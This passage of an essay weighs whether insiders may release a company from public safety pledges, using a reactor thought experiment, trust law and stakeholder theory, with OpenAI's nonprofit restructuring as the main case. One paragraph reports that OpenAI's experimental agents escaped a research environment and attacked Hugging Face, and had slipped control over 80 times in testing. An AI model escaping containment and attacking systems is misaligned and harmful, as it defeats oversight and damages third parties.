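| the town | The residents | The residents it reassured | The residents | The residents |
| nobody in particular | Nobody, since there is no promisee | Whoever it meant to reassure and did | Nobody obvious, though residents' interests may justify a duty | Nobody obvious, so residents have a claim only if that serves them |

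Unlike the investors, the employees work beside the reactor, so they benefit from the limit themselves. Sreenivasan writes that some rights may be unwaivable to protect the person who holds them, such as the right not to work in unsafe conditions. If the higher pressure makes the plant unsafe to work in, the employees' unanimous vote may not waive even their own claims. An employee might also have asked for the pledge to protect her children in the town. On Hart's view, she could still release it, and the children would have no say.

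On all these theories, only someone outside the company can release it from a pledge it made to the town. But "the town" is ambiguous. If it means the municipality, the council can release the company through its usual procedures. If it means the residents individually, each can waive only her own claim, and the reactor can't run at a different pressure for each of them. If 49,999 residents accept $400 each and one refuses, the company must still keep the limit, and that resident can demand a fortune for her consent.

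This is a real drawback of the view that only promisees can release a promise, but it doesn't give insiders the power to do so. It is a reason for the company to make its promise to a body that can negotiate, such as the council, and for residents to want such a body.

### Whether anyone can promise the public

Many safety missions have the fourth wording, in which a company publishes a statement that it will or won't do something without saying whom it is addressing. OpenAI's Charter is an example.

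One old reason to doubt that such statements are promises comes from Roman law, where a binding verbal promise required the promisee to speak first. It was made by question and answer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces the jurist Gaius's list of the formulas, which includes "Do you promise? I promise". Modern writers are less strict, but Molina and others still require uptake, meaning that the other person takes up the claim they are offered. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law reprinted in part in Open Casebook's *Introduction*, defines the promisee as the person to whom the promisor's statement "is addressed".

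The insiders might add that people can hear a solemn promise without being the ones it was made to. Thomas Aquinas held that a vow is a promise to God, sometimes made before human witnesses. The witnesses can testify to what the person vowed, but they can't release him from it. A company that reads out its values at a ceremony could say that the townspeople in the audience were only witnesses. This defence has an obvious gap, because a company doesn't make its pledge to God, and if it made the pledge to anyone, it was to the people it wanted to impress.

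A promise also doesn't need a named recipient. If a poster offers $100 to whoever finds a lost cat, the person who brings the cat home has a claim to the money. In a reply to Cornell, Jonker (2023) argues that claim-rights can be general, unspecified or indefinite. A description such as "everyone who lives within two miles of the plant" should be definite enough.

Uptake is a bigger difficulty. Suppose 2,000 residents came to the town meeting and went home reassured, while the other 48,000 never heard of the pledge. Principle F covers only the 2,000, because the others can't have been assured of intentions they never heard about. In practice the others get the same protection, because the company can't run the reactor at different pressures for different residents. But the 2,000 can bargain that protection away. If the company later puts the pledge on a sign at the town boundary, it extends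 its assurance to everyone who reads the sign and welcomes what it says, and it then needs a release from them as well.

Nothing the company says today can reassure a child born next year. She may hear the pledge when she is older, if the company is still repeating it. Until then her parents could accept it on her behalf, but they would then hold the power to release the company, and she would be in the same position as the mother in Hart's example. She fares better under theories that base rights on interests. According to the Pomona College notes, Raz's condition for being able to hold rights is that a person's well-being has ultimate value. Hers will have that from the day she is born, whether or not she has heard of the reactor.

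A promise to humanity raises all these problems at once. Most of its recipients will never hear of it, many don't exist yet, and no council can release the promisor on everyone's behalf. It may still be a promise, although some people will object that a promisee must be able to release any promise. If you promise a dying man that you will look after his dog, nobody can release you after his death, but most people think you should still look after the dog. A company that makes such a promise may have been reckless, but that doesn't give its own board the power to release the company.

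OpenAI may also have meant its offer to assist a careful rival as reassurance for a smaller group within the larger one, such as researchers who feared a race and were deciding whether to work there. If the offer reassured them, then by Scanlon's principle OpenAI owed it to them to keep it. Some of them would be insiders who could consent when the company dropped the offer, but others would have left or never joined.

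Even a pledge addressed to no one may bind. In another passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Thomas Hobbes distinguished two ways of laying down a right. A man transfers it if he means particular people to benefit, and renounces it if he doesn't care who does. Either way, Hobbes wrote, he must not hinder the people to whom he has granted or abandoned it. This passage supports the insiders' case less than his argument about binding oneself does, because it seems to fit a company that publicly renounces high pressure.

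### What contract law gives a beneficiary

Open Casebook's *Third Party Beneficiaries* describes how reluctant judges were to let anyone sue on a contract that other people had made. They regarded a contract as a private link between its parties, which they called "privity", and seldom asked why lacking it should prevent an outsider from suing.

The American rule changed with *Lawrence v. Fox* (1859). In November 1857 a man called Holly, who owed Lawrence $300, lent Fox the same sum. Fox promised Holly that he would pay Lawrence the next day. When Fox didn't pay, Lawrence sued him and won $344.66 with interest. New York's highest court upheld the verdict, although Fox had made no promise to Lawrence. Courts elsewhere were slower to accept that someone in Lawrence's position could sue, and those in Massachusetts didn't do so until 1979.

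To limit who can sue over a promise made to someone else, judges generally let a beneficiary sue only if the parties to the contract intended to benefit her. They turn away "incidental" beneficiaries, who merely happen to gain. *Third-Party Beneficiaries of Government Contracts* describes two cases in which people relied on promises that companies had made to a city. In one, Ford began building a water tunnel in Detroit in 1929 under a contract that required it to pay for damage to private property. Ford damaged a building and refused to pay. The building's owners sued and won because they were beneficiaries of Ford's promise to the city.

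In the other case, *Moch* (1928), a company had contracted with a city to supply its fire hydrants at a specified pressure. A warehouse burned down, and the owner sued the company for failing to keep the pressure up. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled against the owner. He observed that every sensible city contract benefits the public in some way, so he required proof that the company had meant to answer to individual members of the public as well as to the city. Otherwise, he thought, a visitor who caught a cold in an unheated public building could sue the firm that had agreed to heat it. *Third-Party Beneficiaries of Government Contracts* criticizes the special rule for government contracts that courts built on such reasoning, because the fear of unlimited liability applies just as much to private contracts.

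If the reactor company's contract with its investors said that the limit was there to protect the residents, the residents would have a good argument that they were intended beneficiaries. But the company and the investors might still be able to cancel the limit by agreement. Under section 311 of the Restatement (Second), the promisor and the promisee can change or end the duty by a later agreement unless the contract provides otherwise. They lose that power if the beneficiary, before hearing of the change, materially alters her position in justified reliance on the promise, sues to enforce it, or assents to it at the request of one of the parties. Courts sometimes describe this as her rights "vesting". In a case in Open Casebook's *Third Parties to Contracts*, the court counted it against a woman named Birthe that her rights had not vested when the contracting parties tried to end her interest.

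Under this rule, the company and its investors could lift the limit on Monday if no resident had yet done any of these things. If a family had already bought a house below the plant in reliance on the pledge, the agreement would come too late to defeat their claim. A company that advertises its limit to win the town's goodwill encourages such reliance, and so has less time to change its mind. The company and its investors could also have agreed in the contract never to cancel the duty, and that promise would be binding under the rule.

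Section 311 is a compromise between Hart and his critics. The promisee starts with control over the promise but can lose it because of something the beneficiary does. This is modest evidence against the view that people who make a commitment can always cancel it, since lawyers with no stake in safety missions rejected that view for cases where someone else had made plans based on the promise. It isn't good evidence that beneficiaries have no moral claim before that point. Courts have other reasons to draw the line there, such as letting businesses know what they may have to pay. Contract law also generally requires that the promisor receive something in exchange, so a free promise at a town meeting might not meet the legal standard even though it is still a promise.

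The rule at least requires two parties to agree to the change, and those parties usually have different interests. Holly wanted Fox to pay Lawrence because otherwise Holly would still owe the money. The chemical company's investors have no such reason to hold the company to its pledge. They own the company and stand to gain from the release, so both sides have the same interest when they discuss the town's protection.

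## The case that a protective mission is held on trust

Suppose an aunt leaves $500,000 to two cousins on trust, to pay for her niece's education. The cousins can sell investments or choose between schools without asking the niece. But agreeing with each other to spend the money on a boat for themselves doesn't give them the right to do it, because the aunt gave them control for the niece's sake. Lawyers call people in the cousins' position fiduciaries. On the trust view of a safety mission, the chemical company's insiders are fiduciaries too. They have the power to run the reactor and write its rules, but they hold that power for the people below the plant, and they misuse it if they vote to make themselves richer and the town less safe.

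The trust view allows the insiders some power over the residents' protection, which they would lack if only the residents could release the company. Like a trustee, they must use that power for the beneficiary. They could lift the limit without asking anyone if engineers discovered that the reactor was more likely to leak at low pressure, but they couldn't lift it for the profit. Similarly, the cousins can't let each other off, though an adult niece could if they told her everything.

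The view also accounts for two cases that are difficult for the ethics of promising. A trustee can protect an unborn child, who has not yet accepted anything, and can make a sensible change even if a lone holdout objects.

The trust view requires that somebody gave the insiders something to look after for the town. It isn't clear that anyone did if the founders built the plant with their own money and wrote the pledge themselves. There is much less doubt in the case of a charity, so charity law is the best place to see how the trust view works.

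### How charity law binds the people in charge

Donors give to a charity for a stated purpose, and its directors receive control of the money on those terms. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), the California Court of Appeal repeated the rule that a corporation organized solely for charity holds everything it owns on trust for the purposes in its articles, even if the donors never said how to use their gifts. Directors can't escape this obligation simply by adopting a new purpose. Around 1961 the trustees of a college of osteopathy decided to drop the word "osteopathic" and teach conventional medicine. Nobody had suggested that conventional medicine was less worth teaching, but when a minority of the trustees sued, the California Supreme Court let the suit go ahead.

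The people in charge can't take the property for themselves either. A tax rule that the California Supreme Court quoted in another hospital case exempted a hospital's property only if its owner had "irrevocably dedicated" it to charitable or similar uses, so that it couldn't pass to a private person when the hospital closed.

A charity's beneficiaries usually can't enforce these obligations themselves. Courts have generally heard only people with a definite interest in the property, which someone who might one day need a hospital bed in Los Angeles doesn't have. The attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, sues on the public's behalf because there is "usually no one willing to assume the burdens of a legal action". Outvoted trustees can also sue the majority, according to LexPlug's *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, a brief of the osteopathy case.

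A charitable purpose can become outdated, and the doctrine of cy-près lets a court replace it. A court traditionally asks whether the original purpose has become illegal, impossible or impracticable, and whether the donor had a broader charitable aim that a new purpose could serve. If both are true, the court picks a purpose close to the old one. Many American states now also let courts act when a purpose has become wasteful, and they presume that the donor had the broader aim. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), a Massachusetts court redirected a bequest for the campaign against slavery to helping the people who had been freed, because the country had since abolished slavery.

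If a court applied these tests to the reactor, the insiders would probably lose. The number of trustees who agree is not part of any of the tests, and running at low pressure is still legal and possible. The insiders' best argument would be that the pressure limit is wasteful, but it costs about $6.7 million for each death it prevents, and American regulators have often valued a prevented death at more than $10 million.

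### A hospital that wanted to become clinics

Queen of Angels Hospital opened in Los Angeles in 1927, and Franciscan sisters worked there for decades. By 1971 it was in financial difficulty. Its board approved a plan to lease the hospital to a commercial operator for 25 years, for at least $800,000 a year in the first two years and $1 million a year after that. The board meant to spend much of the rent on free clinics for poor people in east and south central Los Angeles.

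The sisters' order also claimed $16 million for past work. The board unanimously accepted the claim as valid and settled it by promising $200 a month to every sister in the order over 70, whether or not she had ever worked at the hospital. There were 129 sisters over 70. The settlement and similar pensions for up to ten lay employees would together have cost about a third of the later rent.

The trial court allowed the lease and struck down the pensions. The appeal judges rejected both arrangements. They agreed that the order had made its claim honestly but without any reasonable basis, since the sisters had donated whatever work the hospital hadn't paid for at the time. They also held that the corporation couldn't abandon its hospital for clinics. It could keep running a hospital and retain its assets, or stop and lose them to the successors named in its articles, the first of which was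 a hospital in Santa Barbara, "but it cannot do both." The corporation had asked the public for donations as a hospital, and the judges counted that against the board.

The clinics are a harder part of the case than the pensions, because the board wasn't taking anything for itself and free clinics in poor districts might have done more good than the hospital. The judges assumed the clinics were a desirable use of the money but said this was irrelevant. Anyone who accepts the trust view has to accept that it will sometimes block an improvement. But the episode suggests why courts don't let the board decide what counts as an improvement. The directors who wanted the clinics had also agreed, unanimously and in good faith, to pay a groundless claim from the religious order they worked with.

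### An insurer that wanted to stop being a charity

According to Consumer Reports (2013), Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, converted to a for-profit company in 1993. State regulators at first approved the conversion without requiring any payment to charity. A year later, the state's Department of Corporations decided that the deal hadn't protected the charity's assets. The department's commissioner rejected Blue Cross's offer of $100 million, and after negotiations Blue Cross gave all of its assets, worth over $3.2 billion, to two new health foundations. Those assets included an 80% stake in its for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint. Regulators required Blue Cross to dedicate that stake to charity (Los Angeles Times, *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan*, 1996).

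If the two cousins invest the niece's $500,000 well and it doubles, the full $1 million is hers. WellPoint's general counsel told Governing magazine that the charities "were the beneficiaries of our good performance", and the business had grown under its managers. By the same reasoning, though, that growth already belonged to the charities.

The public ended up with about 32 times what the insiders had first offered, but it lost a nonprofit insurer. That exchange is tolerable in health care, because a foundation can pay for treatment, but it would be a bad one for the town below the reactor. If the insiders lifted the limit and endowed a $3 billion foundation, the residents would get excellent burn care but face a hundred times the risk of being injured. Charity law is good at preserving money for a purpose, but a safety mission protects people mostly by restraining what an organisation does,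 and money can't easily replace that restraint.

### OpenAI's plan to buy out its own charity

OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. The Delaware Department of Justice, in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), describes OpenAI's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, including through safe development. OpenAI's 2018 Charter used the language of trust law: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money.

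In late 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. The nonprofit would receive shares and use its wealth for charitable work. The plan resembled the Blue Cross deal, in which the charity gave up the business in exchange for money. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already begun a review that October, after news of the plan broke.

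In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers sent Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, an open letter called *Not For Private Gain*. The title echoed OpenAI's founding certificate, which said the corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person". The signatories argued that control over how OpenAI built its technology was part of what the nonprofit held for the public, so the board would breach its duty by giving it up, no matter how many shares the nonprofit received in return.

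In May 2025 OpenAI changed course and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting" from the two attorneys general. The letter's contribution is hard to judge, but its signatories, unlike the attorneys general, could not sue.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, after both offices had agreed not to object. Delaware's statement and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI contain similar conditions. The nonprofit alone appoints and can remove the company's directors, and it has the same mission as the company. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only that mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This is much stricter than the balancing that a public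 benefit corporation's directors normally do. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings, and the nonprofit had a year to appoint a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board.

This is a large gain for outsiders compared with the reactor vote. It is as if the town had an officer who could make the plant's directors ignore the $20 million whenever they discussed the pressure.

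The conditions on later changes are weaker. OpenAI has to give California 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission or a change of control, but this doesn't give the state a veto. The memorandum also lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give up the special shares on which its control depends. If the board did so, the attorney general would have three weeks to study the decision and would then have to go to court to stop it, under the memorandum or general charity law. Insiders can therefore still start to dismantle the arrangement by agreement, but they have to notify an official who can sue them.

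The Charter's place in the deal is also uncertain. Jennings's office says the company will use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission, while the memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter. One of those principles is the offer to assist a careful rival, which OpenAI left out of its 2026 operating principles. Jennings, as Delaware's attorney general, therefore has good reason to ask whether OpenAI still considers the offer binding.

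### The first year

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit's board did try to use its power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it took him back after most of the staff threatened to leave.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics of OpenAI a year after the deal, found that the company had met the minimum requirement on directors but not its purpose. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. He and Kolter were the only two of its 11 directors who didn't also sit on the company's board. The other nine are responsible for supervising themselves, which is awkward for the trust view because a fiduciary's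 loyalty is most in doubt when she also serves the other side. The critics also reported that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, when Altman and two other OpenAI insiders owned shares in Cerebras.

Their complaints about safety are less conclusive. They count four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years, but a company can reorganize its safety work without reducing it. They also write that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to give the safety committee proper staff and resources. The memorandum gives the committee strong powers and the nonprofit a right to reasonable help from the company's employees, but it sets no minimum staff or budget for the committee. This omission seems serious, because a committee of part-time directors can halt a release only if somebody warns it in time.

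In July 2026 OpenAI's experimental AI agents got out of a research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena in September. In November he sued the nonprofit and the company, calling OpenAI a public nuisance, as Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

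OpenAI can contest these allegations, but two features of the suit matter to the trust view whoever wins. Bonta brought it under unfair-competition and nuisance statutes, which he could have used against a business that had never been a charity. He also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, even though the memorandum provided for regular meetings with his office and timely information about the company's operations. If he is right, even a guardian promised unusually good access had trouble finding out what had happened.

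### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it around $45 million, tried to enforce its mission himself. He had standing to challenge its conversion to a for-profit only if his gifts had created a charitable trust, Fortune (2025) explained. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring because it was "a toss-up" whether they had, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she agreed with Musk that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion does "significant and irreparable harm", Piedmont Exedra reported in *Injunction malfunction* (2025).

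At the trial in spring 2026, OpenAI's lawyer argued that the money had come without conditions, so Musk had no trust to enforce. Under the rule in the Queen of Angels case, a charity's purposes bind its property whatever the donors said, so this argument did not mean that OpenAI could do as it liked with its assets. Conditions mattered because Musk needed a right of his own to sue, as the judge had already ruled that he couldn't sue on the nonprofit's behalf. In a filing that April, OpenAI (2026) added that California law lets only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general seek a director's removal, and that the court supervision Musk wanted would displace the attorneys general.

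The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, dismissing his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Fortune, 2026). Musk had three years to sue. OpenAI argued that his donations stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach wasn't complete, or that he hadn't known of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 led OpenAI to remove its cap on profits. The jurors answered only the questions about timing, so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed its purpose. Musk said he would appeal.

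A short time limit on lawsuits favours insiders who change a mission gradually. Each step looks too small to sue over, and by the time the direction is clear, it is too late to challenge the first steps. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such a case, but this helps only if the attorney general is willing to sue.

### Weak and political guardians

The first serious objection to the trust view is that if the public's rights depend on one official, their protection depends on that official's competence and independence. Nevada also had a nonprofit Blue Cross plan. When Colorado's plan took it over in 1996, Nevada's regulators, including an insurance commissioner who had once worked for Blue Cross, neglected to value the Nevada plan's charitable assets before the assets left the state. Governing reports that Nevada got $1.5 million for a children's health foundation, a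 tiny fraction of what the assets were worth.

The officials who reviewed OpenAI were far more diligent, but they were politicians who answer to local voters. Jennings's office describes her as representing "all of humanity" in this matter, though only the citizens of Delaware, a state of about a million people, can vote her out. California's memorandum begins with several paragraphs about jobs, tax revenue and OpenAI's attachment to the state. It requires the same 21 days' notice for moving the headquarters out of California as for changing the company's mission. OpenAI may have won some goodwill by offering a headquarters in San Francisco, but that does nothing for a person in Lagos whom an unsafe system might harm.

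This weakens the claim that an attorney general's approval makes a change legitimate. California agreed not to object to OpenAI's change but stopped short of approving it, relied on what OpenAI had told it, and reserved its rights. Weak enforcement may let insiders get away with a change, but it doesn't give them the right to make it. A better response is to let more people enforce the trust, as the California Supreme Court did when it allowed outvoted trustees to sue. Legislatures could extend that right to donors, or to a body that represents the people at risk.

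### Investors who paid commercial prices

Investors also object that treating a company like OpenAI as a charity seems unfair to people who put in money expecting a return, and that it may scare off the capital the mission needs. Microsoft, for example, invested billions on negotiated terms. Under the 2025 deal, it kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until OpenAI achieves artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

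The reply is fairly strong in OpenAI's case. The investors bought into the subsidiary of a charity, and OpenAI told them in writing that its duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. They can insist on their contracts, but those contracts gave them a share in a business that someone else controlled for a public purpose. The people in control can't use the investors' expectations as an excuse for abandoning that purpose. If the cousins borrow against the niece's money to start a restaurant, the bank may have a claim on them, but the loan doesn't show that the aunt wanted the money used that way.

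The objection is much stronger for a company that was never a charity, such as Anthropic or the chemical company. The chemical company's investors paid for the plant, and no donor or tax exemption supported the pressure limit. But if the council sold the company its site at half price because of the limit, or engineers accepted lower pay to work at a plant that wouldn't endanger their neighbours, the insiders received those things for a purpose, and Madison's argument about inherited improvements applies. The comparison with the cousins is better the more an organisation has gained by presenting itself as a guardian. If the company gained nothing that way, nobody entrusted it with anything, and the residents would have to object instead that the reactor might kill them.

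## The case that people put at risk must have a say

Even if nobody had made the town a pledge or entrusted the company with anything, the residents could still object that 210 people had made them a hundred times as likely to die in a leak without asking them. They could make the same objection to the plant across the river, whose owners never promised anything.

Business ethicists and democratic theorists have both developed this complaint. But the business ethicists mostly want managers to think about the residents, and managers can do that carefully without giving the residents any power over what happens.

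### Weighing the town's interests without asking the town

The word "stakeholder" in its present sense comes from a 1963 memorandum at the Stanford Research Institute. It was meant to challenge the idea that managers need to respond only to stockholders, according to *Stakeholder Theory* (Parmar, Freeman and colleagues, 2010). In 1984 the management scholar R. Edward Freeman defined a stakeholder as "any group or individual who can affect or is affected by" an organisation's pursuit of its objectives. By this definition, the 50,000 residents are stakeholders as much as the ten investors are.

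Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston later separated three kinds of claim that stakeholder theorists make. Descriptive claims are about what companies do, such as consulting the council before widening a road. Instrumental claims are about results, such as that companies with contented neighbours earn more. Normative claims are about what companies ought to do. Donaldson and Preston thought the normative claims were the core of the theory, whereas Freeman denied that anyone could separate the three so sharply. The reactor vote gives some support to Donaldson and Preston. Managers who ignore the town will probably never suffer for it, because a deadly leak is unlikely during their careers, so if the residents' safety matters only because it affects profits, it may not matter much.

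In *Stakeholder Theory and Organizational Ethics*, Phillips bases his normative claim on fairness, adapting an idea from John Rawls. A group that accepts the benefits of cooperation takes on obligations to those who contributed. If the town built the plant's access road and trained its welders, the company owes the town something in return, even without a contract.

However, this argument protects only those who have benefited the company. Phillips denies that activists or the natural environment are stakeholders in their own right, because the company has accepted no benefits from them. A village ten miles downwind that has never sold the company anything seems to be in the same position, and so does a child born next year. Phillips would answer that companies also have ordinary moral duties, including duties not to do needless harm. That is surely right, but then the village is protected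 by those duties and not by stakeholder theory.

Other theorists have also defined stakeholders narrowly. Parmar and colleagues quote a later definition that covers only groups "that the firm needs in order to exist". In *Stakeholder Theory*, Phillips, Barney and colleagues describe business as relationships among groups the firm depends on. *The Ethical and Environmental Limits of Stakeholder Theory* criticizes this focus on participants in the business. The focus is a particular problem for safety missions, because a company can kill people it does not depend on.

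Even recognized stakeholders seldom get the power to consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* reports that early stakeholder theorists asked managers to "balance" everyone's interests, and that critics complain nobody has explained what balancing involves. In Parmar and colleagues' account, executives should look for solutions that serve many groups at once, but if a trade-off remains, the executives make it. This is partly because stakeholder theorists were writing for managers, and advice to people with power tends to be about using it well rather than giving it away. Critics of letting workers share in decisions also say it slows companies down and makes investors demand better terms, and both problems would be worse if 50,000 residents had a say.

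In most versions the manager does the weighing, but Phillips wants the people affected by a norm to test it through discussion, and Van Buren combines Phillips's principle of fairness with a requirement of consent.

In the reactor case, the manager has to weigh $20 million a year against 2.97 expected deaths. He should keep the limit if he values preventing a death at $10 million, but lift it if he values preventing one at $5 million. He will receive about $95,000 a year if he chooses the lower figure, and the residents can't make him choose the higher one.

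### Duties to owners and duties to everyone else

Goodpaster (1991), in *Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis*, distinguished finding out whom a decision affects from deciding what to do about them. A manager can carefully identify the effects on residents and still regard them only as possible plaintiffs. Goodpaster called this approach strategic and thought it produced "business without ethics". In the approach he called multi-fiduciary, the manager owes the residents the same loyalty he owes the owners. Goodpaster thought this produced "ethics without business", because managers have a special duty to the people whose money they manage. His stakeholder paradox is that going beyond strategy therefore seemed to him "essential, yet in some ways illegitimate" (quoted in Phillips).

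*A Fiduciary Argument Against Stakeholder Theory* (Marcoux 2003) argued for the second half of the paradox. Freeman and William Evan had written that managers must act in stakeholders' interests "as their agent". Marcoux replied that a fiduciary has to put her beneficiary's interests ahead of her own and those of third parties, so she can't be a fiduciary for people whose interests conflict. A personal injury lawyer can represent 200 or 300 clients because each has a separate case, but she couldn't represent both sides in one of them. The reactor's manager would have to do the equivalent, because the reactor has only one pressure setting, and the investors want it higher while the residents want it lower.

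A defender of stakeholder theory could point out that trustees sometimes serve people with opposed interests. A widow may receive the income from a fund during her lifetime and the children the capital after her death, and the trustee has to be fair to both. But in being fair to both, the trustee is no longer doing her best for either. If managers treated the town this way, the town would again depend on the managers' sense of balance.

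But Marcoux's objection gives the insiders little support. He accepts that managers may have extensive obligations to people other than shareholders, and he treats these obligations as side constraints, which restrict what managers may do for the owners. Such constraints could protect the town better than balancing does. If managers may not expose people to a serious risk of death without their agreement, it doesn't matter whether lifting the limit would earn $20 million or $200 million.

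Goodpaster's own solution to the paradox was similar. He relied on the legal maxim that nobody can give what he doesn't have. An investor has no right to endanger his neighbour for money, so he can't authorize a manager to do it for him.

### What a community may agree on among itself

In the 1990s Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee developed integrative social contracts theory, which takes insiders' consent more seriously. It starts with an imaginary agreement among everyone in the world who takes part in economic life. Donaldson and Dunfee argued that these people would want freedom to form different economic communities and would know that no single rulebook could suit them all. They would therefore leave each community some "moral free space" in which to make norms for its own members. A company, a profession or an industry can be such a community.

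A norm must meet two further conditions before it binds anyone. First, it must be authentic, which means that most members go along with it and all of them have voice and exit. Voice is the chance to speak up about the community's norms, which guards against norms that people follow only because someone is oppressing them. Exit is the freedom to leave, which helps explain why a norm can bind members who dislike it. Second, the norm must be compatible with what Donaldson and Dunfee called hypernorms, moral standards so basic that they apply to every community. They suggested looking for hypernorms where the world's religions, philosophies and cultures converge, but didn't give a fixed list.

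The reactor vote easily passes the test of authenticity if the company is the community. All 210 insiders had a vote and agreed, and an engineer who hated the idea could have resigned. The residents had no vote, and to leave, they would have to sell houses beneath a reactor that has just become a hundred times more dangerous. This doesn't change the result, because voice and exit are protections for members, and the residents aren't members. If the community included the town, the vote would fail the test, because nearly all of the community's members had no say.

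Insiders will prefer the smaller community, so whether the change is legitimate will depend on whether a hypernorm forbids it. Moral traditions agree that you may not kill a stranger for money. They agree less about raising his yearly chance of death to 1 in 17,000, because drivers and ordinary factories also put strangers at risk. A more careful proposed hypernorm would forbid imposing a serious and avoidable risk of death on others who get nothing for it and have had no say. It would be hard to find a tradition that defends doing this. But the company could still argue about what counts as "serious", and the theory gives the residents no part in that argument.

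Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo objected to this feature of the theory. They argued that Donaldson and Dunfee had worked out universal standards by reasoning on everyone's behalf, when legitimacy has to come from real discussion between companies and the people they affect. Donaldson later conceded that he and Dunfee had neglected such discussion. This matters for the reactor because insiders who identify and interpret a hypernorm by themselves are still making a judgment about the town without consulting its residents.

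Discussion can't fully replace fixed limits, though. In Fung and Gray's *Membership within and beyond Borders* (2024), the political theorist Joseph Carens considers temporary migrant workers who would give up basic rights to be let into a rich country. He argues that a democratic state may not take those rights away even if the workers agree, because "Desperate people will agree to almost anything." If the plant were the only employer in a poor town, people might vote for higher pressure only because they badly needed the work.

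### Everyone whose interests a decision affects

Democratic theorists start with the people who are affected by a decision but have no part in making it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray say that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it, and they trace this modern principle to a maxim of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl applied the principle to governments, but many recent writers also apply it to companies and even to individuals.

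Fung and Gray's opening example comes from a novel by Neal Stephenson, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. The climate improves in some countries, while others get worse storms. Fung and Gray ask whether people in the harmed countries should still have a say if the American public fully supports him. The American voters are in much the same position as the reactor's insiders. They have the recognized right to decide, and they expect to gain, but their agreement doesn't weaken the storms elsewhere.

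The principle is hard to apply if only people a decision actually affects may vote on it, because nobody can know who is entitled to vote until the vote is over. If the insiders lift the pressure limit, the residents had a right to vote, but if the insiders keep it, it seems the residents had no such right, because nothing changes for them.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin tackled this problem in 2007 by including everyone a decision might affect. But who might be affected depends on which options somebody could propose. The company might move the reactor upriver or sell it abroad, and each option brings in more people. Goodin accepted the consequence that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that this is the only coherent reading but argues that it defeats the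 principle's purpose, which was to show where the boundaries of a democratic community should lie.

The town doesn't need an exact boundary. The company's estimate of 3,000 deaths must rest on some idea of how far a leak would spread. It may be unclear whether to include a farm at the edge of that area, but that doesn't justify leaving out the streets directly below the plant. Mark Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, also narrows the principle to people's essential interests in developing themselves and governing their own lives. On that version, a café owner gets a vote on whether the plant may endanger his life, but probably not on whether it closes, even if he would lose his lunch trade. A commitment to protect all of humanity is different because the area at risk is the whole world, which makes Goodin's conclusion look less extravagant.

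People also have unequal stakes. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss whether a person's vote should count in proportion to how much the decision affects her. In the reactor case, if preventing a death is worth $10 million, the extra danger costs each resident about $594 a year, while each insider gains about $95,000. One insider would therefore get as many votes as 160 residents. Together, the residents would have about 60% of the votes and could keep the limit. At $5 million per death, they would have about 43% and lose. The weighted vote gives the same answers as the manager's calculation because both compare the residents' total losses with the insiders' total gains. Anyone who wants the residents' say to do more than repeat that calculation has a reason to prefer equal votes for everyone whose stake is above some threshold.

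### Four suitors

The philosopher Robert Nozick offered a well-known counterexample to the all-affected principle. Four men want to marry the same woman. Her decision will affect each of them deeply, but none of them has a right to vote on it. The insiders could argue that they are like the woman because the reactor is theirs and the residents merely have strong feelings about what they do with it.

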